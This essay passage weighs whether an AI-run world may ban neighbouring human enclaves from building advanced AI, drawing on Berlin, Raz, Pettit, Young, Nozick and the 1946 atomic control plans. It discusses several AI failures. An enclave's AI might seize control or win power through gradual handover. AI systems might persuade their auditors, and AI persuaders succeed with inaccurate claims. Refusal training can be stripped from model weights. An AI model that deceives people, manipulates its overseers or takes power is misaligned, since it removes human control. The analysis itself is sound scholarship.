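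On this account, a scientist who wants to build AI is equally unfree whether her neighbours outvote her or outsiders forbid it. Berlin pointed out that a democracy may take away liberties that a liberal-minded despot would allow. An AI-run world that banned one technology and otherwise left the enclave alone might be such a despot, and the residents could have more negative freedom than most people have today.

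Outsiders still could not claim that the ban made residents freer. Berlin accepted that some people's liberty must depend on restraining others, but he insisted that people who give up freedom for justice or happiness become less free.

Negative freedom also leaves out what many dissenters care about most. Berlin distinguished the question of how far a government interferes from that of who governs. People who left an AI-run world to escape its rulers were asking the second question, which Berlin connected with "positive" freedom, the wish to be one's own master. He was wary of positive freedom because rulers can claim to know what a person's "real" self wants. That claim could sound very convincing if AI systems predicted people's choices better than the people themselves did.

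### Having enough to choose from

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz held that to shape their own lives, people need appropriate mental abilities, an adequate range of options, and independence (Davradou and Wood, 2000, *The Promotion of Individual Autonomy in Environmental Ethics*). By independence, he meant freedom from coercion and manipulation.

He illustrated the need for options with two people who cannot shape their own lives. The first is a man who has fallen into a pit and cannot climb out or call for help. He has enough food to survive, but he can decide nothing more important than when to eat or whether to scratch his ear. The second is a woman who shares a small island with a fierce animal that is always hunting her. Her decisions matter enormously, but she can think only about staying alive.

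Residents of an enclave without AI could still marry, farm, teach, compose music, worship and run for office, so their situation would not be much like that of the man in Raz's pit. Raz required an adequate range of options, not the widest possible one, and people led full lives before anyone had AI. The ban would rule out a career in AI research. Some other careers might come to seem pointless, such as mathematics if outside systems had already solved the problems a mathematician was working on, but that could happen without a ban.

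The hunted woman is a more worrying comparison. Residents might have many options on paper but have to judge each one by whether it could provoke the AI-run world. They might hesitate to expand a university or sign a trade agreement with another enclave. A disarmed community that did not trust its neighbour could live like this for generations, and so could one that built its own AI and then had to race to keep up.

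The philosopher Steven Wall argues in *Autonomy and Options* that options must also engage the person who has them. Someone in the independent enclave whose ambition is to build thinking machines gains little from a choice of ten kinds of farming.

But Wall also thinks that people may do better without some enticing options, such as Ulysses' chance to hear the sirens' song. He argues that an environment that supports autonomy has a conservative side, which is in tension with constant technological change. This argument comes close to defending the abstaining enclave. If one farmer there began to use AI, his neighbours might have to copy him or go out of business, and the way of life they had all chosen would disappear. A ban could protect their choice, perhaps better if they could not repeal it on impulse.

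The same reasoning works less well for the grandchildren in the inherited enclave. Wall distinguishes a life that someone once freely chose from one in which the person keeps making choices. He uses John Stuart Mill's view that Mormon women freely entered polygamous marriages that were nonetheless a form of slavery. Wall's own account requires continuing choice, though it allows binding commitments that leave enough options open. The grandchildren never chose the ban. They might still have enough good options to live autonomously in Raz's sense, so the ban is fairly easy to reconcile with Raz's account even in their case.

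Outsiders might add that building dangerous AI is a bad option, so a ban takes away nothing of value. Raz gave this view some support when he wrote that "Autonomy is valuable only if exercised in pursuit of the good", a line quoted in Penner's *Taking Raz Seriously*. *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* concludes that this claim is too strong, and Wall argues that some people may need access to bad options. In any case, "bad option" does not describe advanced AI very well, because the same system would have many good uses.

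### Having no master

On Berlin's definition, a slave is fairly free if he has a kindly master who almost never interferes with him. The philosopher Philip Pettit disagrees, because the master could interfere whenever he liked. Pettit defines freedom as non-domination, which people have to the extent that nobody else has "the capacity to interfere in their affairs on an arbitrary basis" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism*).

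The encyclopedia's second example is a colony that its imperial rulers mostly neglect. The colonists win independence, and their new government passes more laws than the empire did. They now face more interference, but many people would say they have become freer.

An enclave beside an AI-run world is rather like a colony that its rulers neglect. Outsiders dominate the enclave if only their own restraint keeps them from taking its land or tightening the ban, even if they never do either. This explains why dissenters might object to a comfortable territory with generous neighbours, and it supports the case against the ban better than Berlin's or Raz's arguments do.

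Outsiders who were overwhelmingly stronger would dominate the enclave with or without a ban. The handover to AI would have caused that domination, and letting the enclave build its own AI might not end it. The ban makes it worse only if the enclave's AI would have made interference harder, for example by threatening invaders with heavy losses. The argument that the ban defeats the enclave's purpose is flawed because it relies on comparing the enclave with a community that controls its own conditions. The right comparison is with the same enclave without the ban, which might not control very much either.

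An enclave with dangerous AI could also dominate other people. If it could release a pathogen whenever it liked, everyone within reach would depend on its goodwill, so outsiders have a claim to non-domination too.

Philosophers disagree about what makes power arbitrary. Some think power is acceptable if it is reliably controlled by rules that everyone knows. Others think the people subject to the power must control it. In an example of Pettit's, Andrea gives Bob the keys to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return them only at 24 hours' notice. Bob can refuse her tonight without being her master, because he is following her instructions.

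An abstaining enclave could make a similar arrangement, for example by asking outsiders to keep AI chips away from it and to wait a year before acting on any change of mind. The Non-Proliferation Treaty applies the same idea to nations by requiring members to give three months' notice before leaving. A permanent ban is different because outsiders never have to lift it, as if Bob never had to return Andrea's keys. In the inherited enclave, the ban also binds the founders' descendants, who never asked outsiders to enforce it.

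Precise limits and an independent court could still prevent outsiders from stretching the ban the way China stretched its security exception in Hong Kong. These safeguards might satisfy philosophers who ask only for effective rules, but not those who think the grandchildren must have some control over the ban.

### Having a voice in the neighbours' rules

In *Self-determination as non-domination* (2005), the political theorist Iris Marion Young applied this idea to whole peoples. She observed that a strong neighbour can dominate a community without entering it, by setting the conditions under which it must act. The American government, for example, seldom tries to interfere in Mexico's internal affairs, but it can limit Mexico's options because the two economies depend on each other and are very unequal. A right to be left alone does not solve this problem, and it can also leave women or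 minorities within a community unprotected from their own government.

Young proposed that communities should normally stay out of one another's affairs but share institutions for problems that affect them jointly. A community that believes another's actions are harming it could demand negotiations. All members would have equal status in the shared institutions, and weak or poor ones would get enough support to negotiate competently.

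She modelled this on the claims of Indigenous peoples. She wrote that almost none of these peoples seek a separate state, but almost none think control over language and culture is enough without land and resources. Kuokkanen and Maddison (2025), in *Reclaiming democracy through Indigenous self determination*, similarly describe two aspects of Indigenous self-determination: autonomy over internal affairs and participation in the wider society.

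On Young's account, the AI-run world could demand talks about an enclave's AI project, and the enclave could do the same about the outsiders' systems. A ban could be compatible with self-determination if the enclave had an equal say in it, but the stronger side could not fairly dictate the same ban. A jointly decided ban might even bind only the enclave, because Young thought that communities with different histories and amounts of power could fairly have different rights.

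This would suit the independent enclave well, and it would give the grandchildren somewhere to ask for a change. It would be awkward for the abstaining enclave, which would have to send representatives to institutions run partly by AI systems to protect its life without AI.

| What self-government requires | Abstaining enclave | Independent enclave | Inherited enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| No interference (Berlin) | Little lost apart from inspections | An important liberty lost | The same liberty lost once people want AI |
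| Enough good options (Raz) | The ban may protect its way of life | Probably satisfied, but not for everyone | Probably satisfied, though nobody there chose the ban |
| No master (Pettit) | Satisfied on this point if it can cancel the ban | Dominated; the ban adds to this if AI would help it resist | Dominated unless its people can reopen the ban |
| A voice in shared rules (Young) | Satisfied only if it joins institutions it distrusts | Satisfied if it had an equal say | Satisfied if its people can renegotiate |

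The argument against the ban is strongest for the independent and inherited enclaves, when outsiders impose the ban and residents cannot renegotiate it. For the abstaining enclave, defenders of the ban can fairly reply that it restricts residents very little, because they would live the same way without it.

That reply is right about daily life, but it leaves out a smaller loss. Amish communities decide for themselves which technologies to accept, and some allow telephones in a shared building but not in the home. If the law forbade the Amish to own cars, most would live as they do now, but going without a car would no longer be their decision. Wall describes someone who weighs several options, picks one, and then learns it was the only one available. Such a person might reasonably feel the choice had lacked something.

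### Medicine from a single supplier

An enclave without advanced AI would probably import many of the technology's benefits. Medicine may matter most, because outside systems might find cures that human researchers would need decades to find. Importing medicine does not in itself threaten self-government. Most small countries make few of their own drugs, but they can usually buy from several competing companies.

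Relying on one supplier is riskier, even if the supplier means well. During the COVID-19 pandemic, COVAX, a programme that supplied vaccines to poorer countries, relied heavily on one Indian manufacturer. When infections surged in India in March 2021, the government held back exports to vaccinate its own people, and deliveries to many African countries stalled for months. Health ministers in those countries could do little about India's decision, even though India did not want to control them.

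The form of the help matters too. An enclave can stockpile a vaccine, and if it has the recipe, its own chemists may be able to make more without AI. A diagnostic system that runs on outside computers can't be stockpiled, and its operator might see every patient's records. So the enclave would do better to ask for recipes than for services. But nobody can supply a vaccine recipe for a disease that hasn't appeared yet, so the enclave would still depend on outside help when a new one emerged.

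Brixel (2023), in *Freedom, Desire, and Necessity*, argues that both coercion by other people and bad circumstances can compromise autonomy. His example is a sailor who throws goods overboard in a storm to save herself and her ship. An enclave's government might be in a similar position during an epidemic if it had to accept whatever terms outsiders attached to a medicine. On Berlin's definition, it would lose no political liberty if the outsiders had not caused its predicament, which suggests that his definition omits something important.

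Even a supplier that never refused a request would not remove the problem entirely. Wall considers a person who always gets what he would have chosen but has no control over whether he gets it. His life suits him, but he isn't shaping it. Likewise, people in an enclave with excellent imported medicine could be healthy and still have no control over whether they get it, although many parents of sick children would gladly accept that.

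### An electorate that outsiders can persuade

An enclave can also lose control of its decisions if outsiders are very good at changing its voters' minds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes autonomy as living by one's own reasons, not ones produced by manipulation. Persuasion is not always manipulation, but it becomes worrying when one side is much better at it and listeners cannot tell whether that side's claims are true.

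*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals from 0 to 100, chatted with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. In the first experiment, half of these conversations lasted 14 minutes or less. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

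| Human persuaders | Points by which they shifted opinion | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters were well placed to win. They included four world champions, chose the proposals, and each did about eight hours of paid research. The best performers in most groups could win up to £1,000. For the coaching, 43 of them returned to practise against the AI that had beaten them, and they could see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations.

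In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who talked to an AI gave about 21 pence more than the comparison group, while those who talked to professional fundraisers gave about 7 pence more.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can supply. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and message length, it did no better than the coached debaters. Conversations with more checkable claims were more persuasive, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones. Participants were also very poor at noticing when a persuader made things up.

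When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The participants were online survey volunteers talking to strangers, and experienced politicians or negotiators might do better than the people in these experiments. The results do not show that an AI could persuade a community to give up its deepest beliefs.

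However, a short-lived change of opinion may be enough to swing a vote. Among participants who had opposed a proposal, 48 percent supported it just after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to the groups of humans. An enclave would be most vulnerable when voting on something it could not undo, such as selling land or accepting a permanent treaty, especially if the vote could be repeated after every refusal, as in Palau.

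An AI of its own might help the enclave check outside claims as fast as they arrived, though the experiments did not test this. A borrowed system would be less trustworthy. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that even if both sides of a debate have equal access to the best AI, its suppliers could decide which positions it argues for.

An enclave could also use simpler defences, such as keeping outside chatbots out of its campaigns or requiring two votes, held a year apart, on anything permanent. Warning labels would probably not be enough, since Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. The abstaining enclave would be fairly safe if its members rarely talked to machines, but the independent enclave would be harder to protect if its people used outside AI every day for work and medical advice.

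### Terms written by the other side

An enclave would have to agree on borders, trade and inspections with a party that was much better at writing contracts. The Treaty of Waitangi shows how badly this can go even between humans. In 1840, the missionary Henry Williams and his son translated the British draft into Māori overnight. The chiefs gave up sovereignty in the English text, but in the Māori text they gave up *kāwanatanga*, or governorship, and kept *tino rangatiratanga*, or full chieftainship, over their lands and treasures. More than 500 chiefs signed, most of them on the Māori text, and New Zealanders still argue about what they agreed to.

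An enclave could reduce this risk by insisting on a short treaty and writing the first draft itself. It could also ask for a rule that any unclear term has the meaning the enclave gave it. Similarly, American courts are supposed to read treaties with tribes as the tribes would have understood them.

These measures would help against tricks in the wording, but not against a party that could predict much better how the terms would work out in 30 years. The enclave could understand every sentence and still make a bad deal, as a chess beginner can know all the rules and still lose. Only an adviser about as capable as the outsiders' AI would remove this disadvantage, and the ban would stop the enclave from building one. Young's principle of supporting weak communities would require the outsiders to provide one, but then the enclave would again have an adviser supplied by the other side.

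This seems a stronger objection to the ban than the dependence on imported medicine. An enclave can govern itself while importing its drugs, but its self-government is more doubtful if it cannot tell what it is agreeing to.

### What communities already ask for

Some communities already want AI of their own, which is slight evidence of what people in an enclave might value. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, wanted software that could transcribe its archive of Māori speech. In 2018, it asked the public for help, and about 2,500 people recorded some 300 hours of speech in ten days. Te Hiku trained its own speech recognition system on the recordings and has refused to give them to large technology companies. Under its licence, Te Hiku guards the data for the community rather than owning it.

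Te Hiku Media did not need advanced AI for this, and its training runs almost certainly fell far below the level at which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would require permission. A ban could therefore allow this kind of project. But Te Hiku Media relied on American chips and software tools, so control over data did not make it fully independent.

Several governments are also paying for "sovereign AI", which usually means computers and models under national control. Canada set aside C$2 billion for AI computing in 2024. In 2025, Swiss public institutions released Apertus, an open model with 70 billion parameters trained on about 15 trillion tokens, or pieces of text. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token, which puts Apertus at about 6.3 × 10^24 operations. That is about six times the draft treaty's main limit,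 even though Apertus was well behind the best models of its time. A limit that low would forbid some projects that communities want for reasons unrelated to power over their neighbours.

Sovereign AI programmes are weaker evidence of what self-government requires than Te Hiku Media's project is, because governments also want jobs, prestige and business for local companies, and most of these programmes use foreign chips. But governments often justify them partly by the risk that a foreign supplier might cut off access, and an enclave would have far more reason to fear that than Canada or Switzerland does.

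Montana went furthest in treating computing as a right. Its Right to Compute Act of 2025 requires any government restriction on privately owning or using computing resources for lawful purposes to be demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. The law restrains Montana's own government, not what one community may demand of another, and its supporters also hoped to attract data centres. Even so, its test would be reasonable for an enclave treaty. A ban on advanced AI might meet that test if the danger to outsiders was real and nothing milder would work, but a ban on all AI almost certainly would not.

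### Provinces without armies

Defenders of the ban can point out that many self-governing communities lack powers that seem essential to a state. Canadian provinces have no armies, but they run their own schools, hospitals and courts. Quebec also has its own civil law and language policy, and it held referendums on independence in 1980 and 1995. Canada did not send soldiers to stop the 1995 vote, in which only 50.6 percent chose to stay.

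This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a community must own every important source of power. It works partly because Quebecers have some say over the power they do not own. They elect 78 of the 343 members of Canada's House of Commons, and three of the nine judges on the Supreme Court must come from Quebec. If the federal government misused the army against them, they could turn to their votes and the courts. An enclave that had withdrawn from the AI-run world's institutions would have no such votes or courts to turn to.

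The comparison therefore supports Young's proposal better than it supports a simple ban. An enclave could more safely go without its own advanced AI if it had some say over how outsiders used theirs. Many residents might refuse that arrangement because they left to escape those institutions. They would then have neither their own AI nor any influence over their neighbours' AI, and no Canadian province has had to accept the equivalent for armies.

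Giving up an army also affects fewer activities than giving up AI. A province can run schools without soldiers, as an enclave can without AI, but the enclave may need AI in its schools, hospitals and businesses if it wants them to keep pace with those outside.

### If the enclave's own AI took over

The independent enclave wants AI so that it isn't ruled by the systems outside, but a superintelligence of its own might rule it instead. The system might have goals its builders did not intend and seize control, or the residents might hand over power a little at a time. If its budgets were better than the treasurer's every year, voters would soon ask why the treasurer ever overruled it. After a generation, perhaps nobody would know how to write a budget without it. Rivalry with the AI-run world would make this gradual handover more likely, because an enclave that waited for human committees would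 react more slowly than its neighbour.

Supervising the system would also be difficult. Hackenburg and colleagues raise the possibility that AI systems with harmful goals could persuade the people who audit them. A small community would have few auditors, and they would probably talk to the system every day.

If building a superintelligence would end human self-government in the enclave, forbidding one could help preserve it. This is probably the best reply to the argument that a ban defeats the enclave's purpose, because it appeals to the same purpose. It is a weaker reason to ban systems that residents could still understand and switch off, and no reason to ban something like Te Hiku Media's speech recognition.

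It also does not show that outsiders should decide. A community that understood the danger could ban superintelligence itself and keep the power to change its mind, like Andrea with her cupboard. Outsiders who insisted on deciding would be in an odd position, because they would be warning the enclave against a kind of government they had accepted for themselves.

Some residents might still prefer rule by an AI they had designed to domination by one designed by others. They could choose its aims and try to build in limits, such as regular elections that could remove it. The colony in the encyclopedia's example seemed freer under its own busy government than under a distant empire, but its people could control that government. A superintelligence that its makers could not remove would be more like a new empire. Grandchildren who were happy to be ruled by AI could move to the AI-run world if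 it let them in, but moving would not help those who wanted advanced AI that humans still controlled.

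## Arrangements between a full ban and full freedom

Outsiders who forbid an enclave to build advanced AI may owe it something in return, even if the ban is justified. Several arrangements between a full ban and full freedom are ways to compensate the enclave.

### What a ban owes to the people it restricts

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick considered a driver with epilepsy. He might drive all his life without hurting anyone, but other people may forbid him to drive because he could have a seizure at the wheel. In a society that depends on cars, he then has to pay for taxis or a chauffeur. Under Nozick's principle of compensation, the people made safer by such a ban must make up for the disadvantage it causes.

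Nozick's reason is that nobody can tell which risky drivers will turn out to be harmless. The ban therefore restricts some people who would never have done any damage, and he asks why they should bear the full burden because nobody can identify them.

Nozick's principle requires compensation only for people whom a ban leaves worse off than "the normal situation". People who stop a man from playing Russian roulette on them owe him nothing. A factory's neighbours also owe its owner nothing for forbidding an unusually dangerous process, if he has other ways to earn a living.

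Nozick argues that outsiders may have a right to forbid something only on condition that they compensate the people they restrict. This is his reply to the objection that outsiders either have a right to forbid it, and so owe nothing, or have no such right and should stop forbidding it.

A standard objection to Nozick's principle is that it lets others take away people's rights as long as they compensate them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* explains this using the legal distinction between property rules and liability rules. A property rule lets an owner refuse any offer, while a liability rule lets others take what they want if they compensate the owner. Nozick's principle gives restricted people only a liability rule, although he insists elsewhere that nobody may use people without their consent. If self-government deserves a property rule,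 outsiders may not take it from an enclave that refuses their offer, however much medicine they provide in return.

Whether an enclave may build advanced AI, and what it is owed if it may not, depends largely on what is normal. Training a superintelligence looks more like playing Russian roulette than like driving, which is a normal risk. But if almost everyone outside relied on advanced AI for health care and advice, a community without these benefits would be much worse off than normal. Outsiders would then owe it a substitute for the benefits, but not permission to build the system.

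The principle also limits the payment. Suppose a ban would make the enclave lose benefits worth 20 and give the outsiders safety worth 50. If the enclave were free to build, it could demand up to 50 for holding back. Nozick would give it 20 at most, because he thinks people should not profit from agreeing not to endanger others. If the enclave would instead lose 60, the outsiders would not pay that much for safety worth 50 to them, and Nozick thinks they should not then impose the ban.

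In *Nozick, prohibition, and no-fault motor insurance*, Handfield points out that Nozick seems to measure disadvantage by an objective standard. Someone who loves hunting down the people who have wronged her loses a great deal when a state forbids private justice, but Nozick offers her only ordinary protection in compensation. The independent enclave, which wants AI so that outside systems don't rule it, would be in her position. Imported medicine might make up for its losses by an objective standard without giving it the control it wanted. The abstaining enclave, which rejects AI on principle, would be owed very little, except perhaps compensation for the nuisance of inspections.

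An arms ban fits Nozick's argument even better. His minimal state may stop people from enforcing their own rights, but it must then offer protection to those it disadvantages by doing so. Outsiders who disarmed an enclave would likewise owe it protection. But they would also be its most likely attackers, and because of the commitment problem, the enclave could not rely on them to keep paying compensation. Compensation the enclave can hold on to, such as its own computers or a vote on the rules, is therefore worth more than a yearly payment.

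Four questions help to compare arrangements between a full ban and full freedom. Would outsiders be safe from the enclave's AI? Would the enclave be safe from outsiders? Would its people still govern themselves? And could each side check what the other was doing?

### Owning the dangerous part in common

Governments seriously discussed one such arrangement in 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs. That March, a committee led by the diplomat Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power company, finished a plan for international control of atomic energy. Consultants led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer had drafted it.

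*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946) expressed doubt that inspectors alone could restrain countries that kept running dangerous plants and competing with one another. It proposed an international Atomic Development Authority to take over any activity that solved one of the three main problems of making a bomb: finding the raw materials, producing plutonium or uranium-235, and turning these into a weapon. The Authority would own the uranium mines and the large reactors, and only it would study atomic explosives. Countries and companies could still use radioactive tracers in medicine, run small research reactors, and eventually generate power with fuel leased from the Authority.

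*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* gives a political reason for leaving the safe work to each country. A complete monopoly would be "hard to live under" and might lose the plan its support. The report adds that dividing the work makes cheating more visible, because it is far easier to discover an operation that should not exist than to tell whether someone is misusing a lawful one. If only the Authority may mine uranium, any other uranium mine is a violation, whatever its owner intends.

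But the division relied on the consultants' doubtful belief that the Authority could "denature" plutonium and uranium-235 so that they would work in reactors but not in bombs, unless someone went through a difficult process to reverse it. They estimated that a country that diverted fuel from a power reactor would need two or three years to make a few bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, note that such denaturing is not technically possible. In a statement that the State Department (1946) released that April, experts already acknowledged that the public had misunderstood how much safety denaturing could offer. An AI treaty could have a similar flaw if it relied on models trained to refuse dangerous requests, because anyone who has the weights may be able to remove the refusals with further training.

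Bernard Baruch, a financier who represented the United States on the UN's atomic energy commission, presented a tougher version in June. In *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he kept the Authority but demanded swift punishment for violators, which no great power could veto. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only once an adequate system of control was working. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, wanted atomic weapons banned first, with existing bombs destroyed within three months, and insisted on keeping the veto. In December, ten countries voted for the American plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto.

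Zaidi and Dafoe think Baruch's plan would have failed almost regardless of how well the negotiators did. Stalin was committed to building a Soviet bomb. Many American officials thought their own bomb gave them an advantage in other disputes, and few feared an arms race. Any order of steps would also have favoured one side. Under the plan, the Soviet Union would have begun by revealing its uranium deposits while the United States still had its bombs. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, complained that his government was asking the Soviets to show their only two cards, what uranium they had and how close they were to a bomb, before it decided whether to continue the game.

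Another obstacle was that monitoring thorough enough to reassure the Americans would also have shown them which sites to bomb. A Soviet adviser, the physicist D. V. Skobeltsyn, also expected any controlling organization to be American in practice. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews work by Boudreaux and colleagues, who conclude that a plan that locks in one country's lead cannot look fair to its rivals. An enclave could make the same objection to an AI authority that its neighbour dominated.

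The full scheme would be even harder to arrange between an enclave and an AI-run world. The outsiders would almost certainly refuse, because they would have to hand their own advanced AI to an authority they shared with the enclaves and give up sole control of their government. *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) suggests that partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a single monopoly. In a partial version for enclaves, enclaves and outsiders might jointly own one advanced system that worked only for the enclaves. Each enclave would run its own weaker AI, and no resident could use the shared system without the other owners' agreement.

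The owners would have to decide where to house the AI. The 1946 consultants wanted to spread the Authority's plants around the world so that no country would gain a sudden advantage if the agreement collapsed. A data centre inside the enclave would protect its people in a similar way. But Baruch warned that a country that seized an atomic plant might build a bomb within 12 months. An enclave that seized a working AI might use it the same day, so the locations that most reassured the enclave would also most worry outsiders.

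### Small systems at home and large ones abroad

A simpler arrangement would let the enclave run its own AI below a cap, much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty lets countries without nuclear weapons use nuclear power. The cap could allow a system that reads medical scans, answers legal questions or helps farmers plan planting. A system built for one medical task need not be able to write software or design weapons. Nobody outside the enclave could switch these systems off.

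Outsiders would be fairly safe as long as the cap fell when training methods improved. Checking compliance with a cap would be harder than checking a complete ban, for the reason the 1946 consultants gave. Under a complete ban, any AI chip that inspectors find is a violation, but if a hospital may have sixteen, they have to find out everything the chips are used for.

Residents could use AI that outsiders run for anything above the cap, with auditors from the enclave checking the service. This would protect the outsiders well, since they could refuse dangerous requests. The treaty could list the permitted grounds for refusal, and the auditors could check a sample of refusals against that list. They could also send the same medical questions from inside and outside the enclave and compare the answers.

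The two arrangements would work better together. A hospital with a modest system of its own could keep treating most patients if the supplier cut it off, so the supplier would have less power over the enclave. Neither arrangement would help much against an invasion.

Residents who wanted nothing to do with outside AI could ask for money instead of services. Handfield notes that if a state forbids people to enforce their own rights, Nozick would let them take a payment and decline the state's services. An enclave could spend the money on human doctors, but those doctors might not be able to match the outsiders' medicine at any price.

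### Inspectors and votes on both sides

Even if both sides had the same inspection rights, outsiders would learn much more about an enclave than the enclave would learn about them. If the enclave had three data centres and the outsiders had 10,000, outsiders who inspected three would see all of the enclave's, while the enclave's inspectors would see only 0.03 percent of the outsiders'. The enclave's inspectors might also understand little of what they saw, while the outsiders' experts would probably understand everything in the enclave.

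The enclave's inspectors would do better to look for things they could recognize, such as armed machines near the border or the new roads and depots an invasion would need. This would give some warning of an attack, even if nobody in the enclave could tell what the AI systems outside intended. Wallace's complaint about the two cards suggests the stronger side should open its sites first, or at least at the same time. An enclave that went first would expose its weakness before it learned anything in return.

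A seat on the body that sets the limits would give the enclave a say in them, as Young's proposal for shared institutions requires. But if the AI-run world held most of the votes, one seat would give the enclave little influence. It would need a veto over some decisions, and the veto was one of the main disputes in 1946. Baruch wanted to remove it only for decisions about punishing violators, but Time's *Faces to the Sun* reports that some delegates privately called even this "unrealistic".

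An enclave treaty could separate making rules from enforcing them. Enclaves could veto a stricter limit or a new kind of inspection, but not action against an enclave that broke a limit it had accepted. Outsiders would worry that the enclaves might use this veto to block cuts to the compute cap. Both sides could agree in advance on a formula, such as cutting the cap by a third if training methods become 50 percent more efficient. The enclaves would then need their veto only for changes to the formula.

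Zaidi and Dafoe think the veto that Baruch opposed was probably worthless anyway, because the only real penalty for a great power would have been war. An enclave's veto would have the same weakness against outsiders willing to break the treaty. It would help more against officials who wanted to tighten the rules a little every year while claiming to respect them.

### A narrow mandate, a court and an end date

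*Urgent Coordination Problems Require Narrow Mandates* argues that the more urgently the world needs a common authority, the fewer other jobs that authority should have. It says, for example, that if activists used the IAEA to promote women's rights in Iran, Iran would stop trusting the agency and end up with nuclear weapons and no progress on women's rights. The essay also praises UniGov, the common government in Alexander's archipelago, for protecting only the right to leave. But Alexander's UniGov also stops wars, carbon emissions and unwanted broadcasts, so it is apparently hard to limit a common government to one job even in a thought experiment.

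A narrow mandate for an enclave might let inspectors look for chips, models and forbidden research, but not act on anything else they found. They would have to ignore an illegal newspaper, for example. Evidence of a massacre would have to go to another body with its own rules, because nobody would want inspectors to ignore it.

A narrow mandate also has to change as the technology does. The 1946 consultants warned that the line between safe and dangerous work "will not stay fixed", and that an agency unable to re-examine it would not deserve confidence. But an enforcer that could redraw the line alone could widen its own powers, as China did in Hong Kong. It would be safer if the enforcer could only propose changes and an independent court had to confirm that each one concerned a real danger from AI. The enclaves could choose half of the judges, and the two halves could agree on a chair.

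Such a court could not force an AI-run world to obey. But it might hold part of the enclave's compensation in advance and release it after an unlawful search or a wrongful refusal of medicine. That would make small abuses expensive but do little to deter an invasion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that Nozick describes no political or constitutional limits on his protective monopoly. A court would provide one if the monopoly accepted its rulings.

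Limits that expire unless both sides renew them would preserve the kind of bargaining power that the Non-Proliferation Treaty's members gave up in 1995. They would also avoid the problem that Palau faced, where a treaty could be put to voters repeatedly until they accepted it once. Outsiders would instead have to win every renewal vote. Their AI could campaign in each one, but a mistake by the voters would last only one term.

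The end date could itself provoke an attack. If the whole ban lapsed on 1 January, outsiders who expected to lose the vote might attack in December, before the enclave could build anything. A smaller change would give them less reason to attack. For example, if the two sides failed to agree, the cap could double, and they could negotiate again a year later. Outsiders might still refuse this arrangement if they thought the existing cap was close to a dangerous level.

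### Permission to build far away

Outsiders could also require people to move far away before building advanced AI, as in Moravec's rule that those who want more than human powers must leave Earth. Distance would protect outsiders against slow threats. The nearest star is about 4.2 light years from the Sun, so a fleet travelling from there at a tenth of the speed of light would take about 42 years to arrive. Light from its launch would arrive after 4.2 years, leaving outsiders almost 38 years to prepare.

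A hostile message, however, would arrive as fast as any warning about it. If it contained a weapon design or the weights of a dangerous model, the distance would not protect outsiders, although they could refuse to listen. Checking on the colony would also be almost impossible, because inspectors could not arrive without notice at a place decades away, and any report they sent home would be years old.

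The arrangement would do little for an enclave on Earth. Its residents could have advanced AI only by leaving the place they wanted to protect, and those who stayed would be as exposed as before. The arrangement is better seen as an exit for scientists who cannot accept the ban than as a way for an enclave to govern itself.

### How the arrangements compare

| Arrangement | Are outsiders safe? | Is the enclave safe? | Do its people govern themselves? | Can each side check? |
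|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jointly owned advanced AI | Yes, unless the enclave seizes it | Safer if the machine is inside the enclave | Partly, since they share control | Fairly well, because any other advanced AI is a violation |
| Capped local AI | Yes, if the cap keeps falling | Its basic services are, but not its territory | Largely, except in negotiation | Poorly for small systems |
| Outside AI with local auditors | Yes | Only while the supplier cooperates | Less, because they depend on the supplier | Well for routine work, poorly for rare advice |
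| Inspection in both directions | Safer | It gets some warning but reveals its weakness | Yes, with some loss of privacy | Well for hardware, poorly for intentions |
| A seat, with a veto on new limits | Yes, if a formula lowers the cap | Against gradual tightening, not against force | Yes | Yes |
| A narrow mandate and a court | Yes, if the mandate can follow the technology | Against abuses, if outsiders obey the court | Yes | Mostly |
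| Limits that expire | Less so after the end date | It gains bargaining power but risks attack near the end date | Yes | Yes, for the date and the vote |
| Building only far away | From slow threats | No | Only those who leave | Hardly at all |

No arrangement in the table passes all four tests, but some tests are easier to meet than others. An enclave can combine the cap with the court and the seat, and each would make up for some of the others' weaknesses. Two problems would remain in any combination because both come from the difference in ability between the enclave and its neighbour.

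### Whether a useful negotiator would be too powerful to permit

Outsiders would set the cap according to how much harm a system could do, but a negotiator's usefulness depends on how capable it is relative to the other side's negotiator. A system about as good as an excellent human lawyer would already nearly meet the definition of advanced AI, and a superintelligence would still outmatch it.

An enclave probably cannot have its own AI negotiator equal to the outsiders' AI under a cap that keeps outsiders safe, because such a system would be far above the cap. To predict how a treaty would work out over 30 years, it would need a deep understanding of technology, politics and war, which would be just as useful for planning an attack.

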